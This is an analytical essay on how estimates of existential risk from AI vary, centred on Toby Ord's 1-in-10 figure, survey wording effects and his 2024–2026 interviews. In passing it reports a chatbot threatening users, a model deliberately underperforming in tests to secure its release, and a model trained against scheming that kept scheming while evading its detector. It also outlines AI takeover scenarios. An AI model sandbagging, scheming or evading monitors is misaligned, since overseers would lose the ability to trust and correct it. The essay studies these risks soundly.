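The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the first survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites this result. Respondents had to decide for themselves what else counted as extremely bad.

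The team invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in the 2023 survey, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation did not mention risk, so that people worried about it would not be especially likely to reply. The median answer among researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of very advanced AI was the same as among everyone else.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

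| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. But the second answer's median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was being inconsistent, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. Adding a hundred-year limit made little difference.

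None of the three questions is about extinction alone, although the paper's table describes the answers as the probability "that AI causes human extinction". The event they describe is much closer to Ord's existential catastrophe. The typical AI researcher in 2023 gave a probability either half of Ord's or equal to it, depending on the wording of the question.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event fell between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

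In February 2026, people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25 per cent and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent and added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Most attendees also worked on reducing these risks for a living, so high estimates are unsurprising.

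A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much the same people's estimates change with the event they are asked about. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that by then it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38 and 2.1 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of individual extinction estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

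The institute found an even larger effect when it questioned college graduates. Those asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others, who saw the odds of some rare events as examples and then answered in odds, gave a median of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by how a question is asked, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent in any survey.

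In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians rose to 40 and 30 per cent. Much of the original gap came from the deadline and the narrow definition, since many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI eventually.

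### When the difference is harmless

Ord only meant to give the right order of magnitude, and a chance of extinction anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent is high enough to worry about, so the difference doesn't affect whether AI risk deserves any attention. But anyone asking whether experts have become more pessimistic since 2020 has to account for it, because a change in definition or time horizon can easily shift an estimate more than the change in opinion does.

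The distinction would also matter less if nearly all AI catastrophes ended in extinction. Someone who expects an AI that takes control to be completely indifferent to people could reasonably believe this. But it is a weak reason to read Ord's own number as an estimate of extinction, because he doubts that AI would want to kill everyone.

For people who care mainly about the long-term future, extinction and a permanent loss of control may be almost equally bad. Greenblatt argues of his own estimates that whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction "probably shouldn't alter your actions much", because in either case humans lose control and the future is likely to be much worse. People trying to prevent takeovers therefore have a good reason not to spend long on that question.

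It is less convincing for anyone concerned with people alive today. Gowers calculates that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. The same reduction in the chance of takeover would save about four million if takeovers killed half of humanity on average. Greenblatt himself notes that some measures could reduce the deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping AI from eventually taking over. Those measures would greatly benefit people alive today but might do almost nothing for humanity's long-term potential.

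## What Ord has said about the estimate since 2020

As of early December 2026, Ord does not appear to have published a new figure for the risk from AI, though he has talked about the subject often. Much of the reasoning behind the 1 in 10 has changed, and his view of when advanced AI will arrive is hard to reconcile with the calculation he used in 2020.

### The 2024 talk

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024, Ord reviewed how four of the book's main risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far".

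The table is so coarse that Ord could have come to believe the risk from AI was 7 per cent, or 15 per cent, and still have written 1 in 10.

The biggest change he described was in the technology. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to win whatever their opponents did. His argument about how AI might take over concerned agents of this kind. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and are not inherently agents, so he said the scenario he had focused on "doesn't directly apply". He expected people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models. But he thought a company might first build a safe, non-agent system and use it for safety research, or governments might ban advanced agents and allow other systems.

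Language models also weaken one of the book's main arguments, that human values are too complicated to convey to a machine. Game-playing systems had no information about those values, whereas a language model trained on about a trillion words has processed many passages in which people judge one another's behaviour. Ord concluded that AI systems could now be given enough information about ethics and that the problem was "making them care". This doesn't resolve Ord's other worry in the book, that a system might understand what people want and work around them anyway.

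Ord still saw the shift to language models as mixed. These models need so much computing power that the once cautious and academic AI labs had come to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly and wanted more control over the research.

Ord thought the race between AI companies was plainly bad. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to challenge Google's search business. It threatened several users, including a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought it was only simulating a vengeful character, not really seeking revenge. He was more worried about the commercial reaction, as Google merged its two AI labs and focused on putting ever larger models into products. He feared that companies that understood the dangers less well than their own researchers did would push for risky releases, resist regulation and make it harder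 to stop in an emergency.

Ord weighed this against a rapid improvement in governance. In the 16 months before the talk, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, leading AI scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. This good news may not be a reason to lower the estimate, because Ord's 1 in 10 already allowed for some of it. He had assumed that people would respond seriously as the danger became clearer.

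### The 2025 interviews

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. Wiblin described the event as humanity "losing most of its potential future value" because of AI this century. This is much closer to Ord's definition than Wiblin's 2020 introduction, which referred to human extinction, but it omits the requirement that the loss be permanent.

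Ord replied, "I'm not sure." He said it had been easier to tell which way many of the other risks had moved. His reasons were much the same as in 2024, but he now put more emphasis on luck. He said AI had turned out to imitate human values and reasoning, and not to be an agent by default, because that was the easiest way to build it, not because anyone had chosen this path for safety. He also saw evidence that the companies would cut corners to win the race.

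He also said that the early stages might be safer because companies were increasingly improving their models' answers by using more computing power on each task, where previously they had relied on training larger models. If a system with dramatic effects on the world needed 10,000 times as much computing power per task as people had expected, work expected to cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000. Wiblin pointed out that there might not be enough computing power in the world to run the number of copies a rebellion would need, and that researchers could study such a system for years before it became cheap. Ord agreed but added that the cost would eventually fall, and neither of them turned this into a probability.

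Part of the good luck was already ending. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast *Within Reason*, Ord explained that companies were again using reinforcement learning, the method behind the old game-playing systems, to improve language models at tasks such as programming. He said this was making the models "more like agents again", which he found sad. He described tests in which a model learned that doing too well would prevent its release, and deliberately did badly.

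The researchers could see this because current models do much of their reasoning in plain English. Ord called this a gift too, and one that developers could easily lose. He described an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model not to scheme, using a detector to catch scheming. By the end, the model was still scheming but the detector no longer caught it.

The host reminded Ord that he had called AI the most speculative of the book's major risks. Ord said it was "certainly less speculative now", but added that some very capable researchers still thought the danger was overblown. His answer doesn't imply a higher estimate, because someone can become more confident that a risk is real without thinking it any larger, especially if their original figure already averaged optimistic and pessimistic views.

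### More kinds of danger, and no breakdown

In the same episode Ord described four main ways in which AI might lead to disaster:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humanity.
- A political leader or the head of an AI company uses AI to seize power, perhaps over the whole world.
- AI helps people develop technologies that cause human extinction, most obviously biological weapons.
- AI systems outcompete people for jobs and income, and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power.

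He didn't know which posed the greatest risk, and noted that some attempts to prevent one of them would make others worse.

The list covers much more than a sudden takeover by unaligned AI, and some of it probably belongs in other rows of the 2020 table. An estimate covering all four dangers could therefore be higher than 1 in 10 even if Ord had not changed his mind about any of them.

Ord said that AI posed the most risk of any threat at the moment, especially for this decade, but he gave no probability and did not divide the risk between extinction and other outcomes. In his list of four dangers, he mentioned extinction only in connection with weapons. The other three, as he described them, are about who ends up in control.

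### The July 2026 interview

Ord returned to the subject in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded on 2 July 2026. Much of the conversation was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. He thought this was unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, a massive and sudden increase in AI's abilities, but found the possibility credible.

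His main reason was that AI research involves much more than programming. It also requires deciding which problems matter and coming up with new designs, and in July he saw little evidence that AI could do this. But he admitted that the field might need no more big ideas. He thought an explosion could well be likely if small adjustments and more computing power were enough.

Ord had come to think that self-improvement accounted for much of the danger in older accounts of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, had imagined a program that repeatedly rewrote its own code and became superintelligent before anyone could intervene. Its makers would have had to get its values right while it was still too primitive to understand English. The process Ord saw in 2026 was more gradual and involved thousands of human researchers who could notice and correct mistakes.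 He considered this "somewhat safer", but still saw four dangers in it.

- Self-improvement might speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research and regulation, so that people reach each new level less prepared.
- A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its own goals.
- Society could miss the intermediate systems whose smaller accidents would have taught it what to regulate.
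- A company that starts one year ahead of its rival could end up five years ahead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. He preferred "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" implies that development will resume by default. He did not know exactly what the moratorium should prohibit, but suggested a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they may improve each year, or a cap on the computing power that companies devote to automating AI research. He thought building superintelligence would lack legitimacy unless at least half the people on Earth thought it was a good idea.

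Ord was fairly hopeful that governments would eventually act. He compared the situation to early 2020, when following the data on Covid-19 had put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. Once the danger was obvious, people acted to protect themselves. He expected that if AI improves gradually enough, leaders will see the threat in the same way, and the United States and China will have good reasons for a treaty.

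Ord's own 2024 account of the pandemic was less encouraging. He said the sense of unity had lasted only a few months before people divided along political and national lines, and that spending on defences against future pandemics had been disappointing even immediately afterwards. Covid-19 is therefore better evidence that governments will react to an immediate threat than that they will maintain a treaty for decades. This matters for the 1 in 10 estimate, which depends on a serious response.

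In the July interview, Ord said that even a 1-in-100 risk of human extinction would amount to 80 million deaths in expectation, more than in the Second World War. He was showing how little certainty someone needs before the problem deserves an enormous effort, not giving his own estimate of the risk.

### What his timeline implies

The new probabilities Ord gave 80,000 Hours were for when transformative AI will arrive. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. He gives it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and would not rule out its arrival within nine months.

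The median conveys little of his uncertainty. Ord had argued in an essay that March that people should have "broad timelines", because experts disagree so much and the better forecasters give very wide ranges. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary released with the interview, gives his 80 per cent range as roughly three years to beyond a hundred. That leaves about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives after the range ends, and so roughly a 90 per cent chance that it arrives by 2120, the end of the hundred years the book covers.

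In 2020 Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of advanced AI arriving within the century by a 1-in-5 chance of catastrophe if it did, which gave an overall risk of 10 per cent. If the chance of arrival is now 90 per cent, at least one of the other two numbers has to change. The risk on arrival falls to about 11 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.9) if the overall risk is still 10 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.2) if the risk on arrival is still 20 per cent. Ord has not made either calculation in public.

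The same arithmetic gives the risk at earlier dates, on the simplifying assumption that transformative AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

| By | Chance it has arrived | Total risk, if 11% on arrival | Total risk, if 20% on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| 2038 | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| 2120 | About 90% | 10% | 18% |

If Ord still thought the arrival of transformative AI carried a 1-in-5 risk, he would now expect as much risk by 2038 as he once expected over a whole century. The risk would probably be even more concentrated in the early years, since he thinks humanity would be least prepared for an early arrival. A late arrival might also be safer because of what caused the delay. He forecasts when transformative AI will exist, not when it could exist, so his forecast includes futures in which a moratorium delays it and gives researchers more time.

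There are good reasons to think that his estimate of the risk on arrival has fallen. Language models have given researchers several advantages that he didn't expect in 2020, and he now thinks self-improvement will probably be gradual. But he has also become more worried about racing, and when Wiblin asked him in 2025, he could not say whether his overall estimate had risen or fallen. Both 10 and 18 per cent are well within the factor of three that he allowed for in the book.

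The comparison is also inexact because Ord has changed what he is forecasting. The 50 per cent in the book was for AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. Some such agents might be too expensive to run in large numbers, so they would not be transformative in his 2026 sense. The new definition also includes the ability to take over the world, which the old one did not require. AI that meets the new definition should be more dangerous on average, so applying the old 1 in 5 to it may understate the risk.

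AI could also reach the new threshold before it meets the book's definition. Ord points out that AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven, and that systems could produce new mathematical results but, as of July, could not run a café at a profit. AI might therefore become able to take over the world while people were still better at many ordinary jobs. The chance of meeting the book's definition by 2120 would then be lower than 90 per cent, and the two sets of numbers would be even harder to combine.
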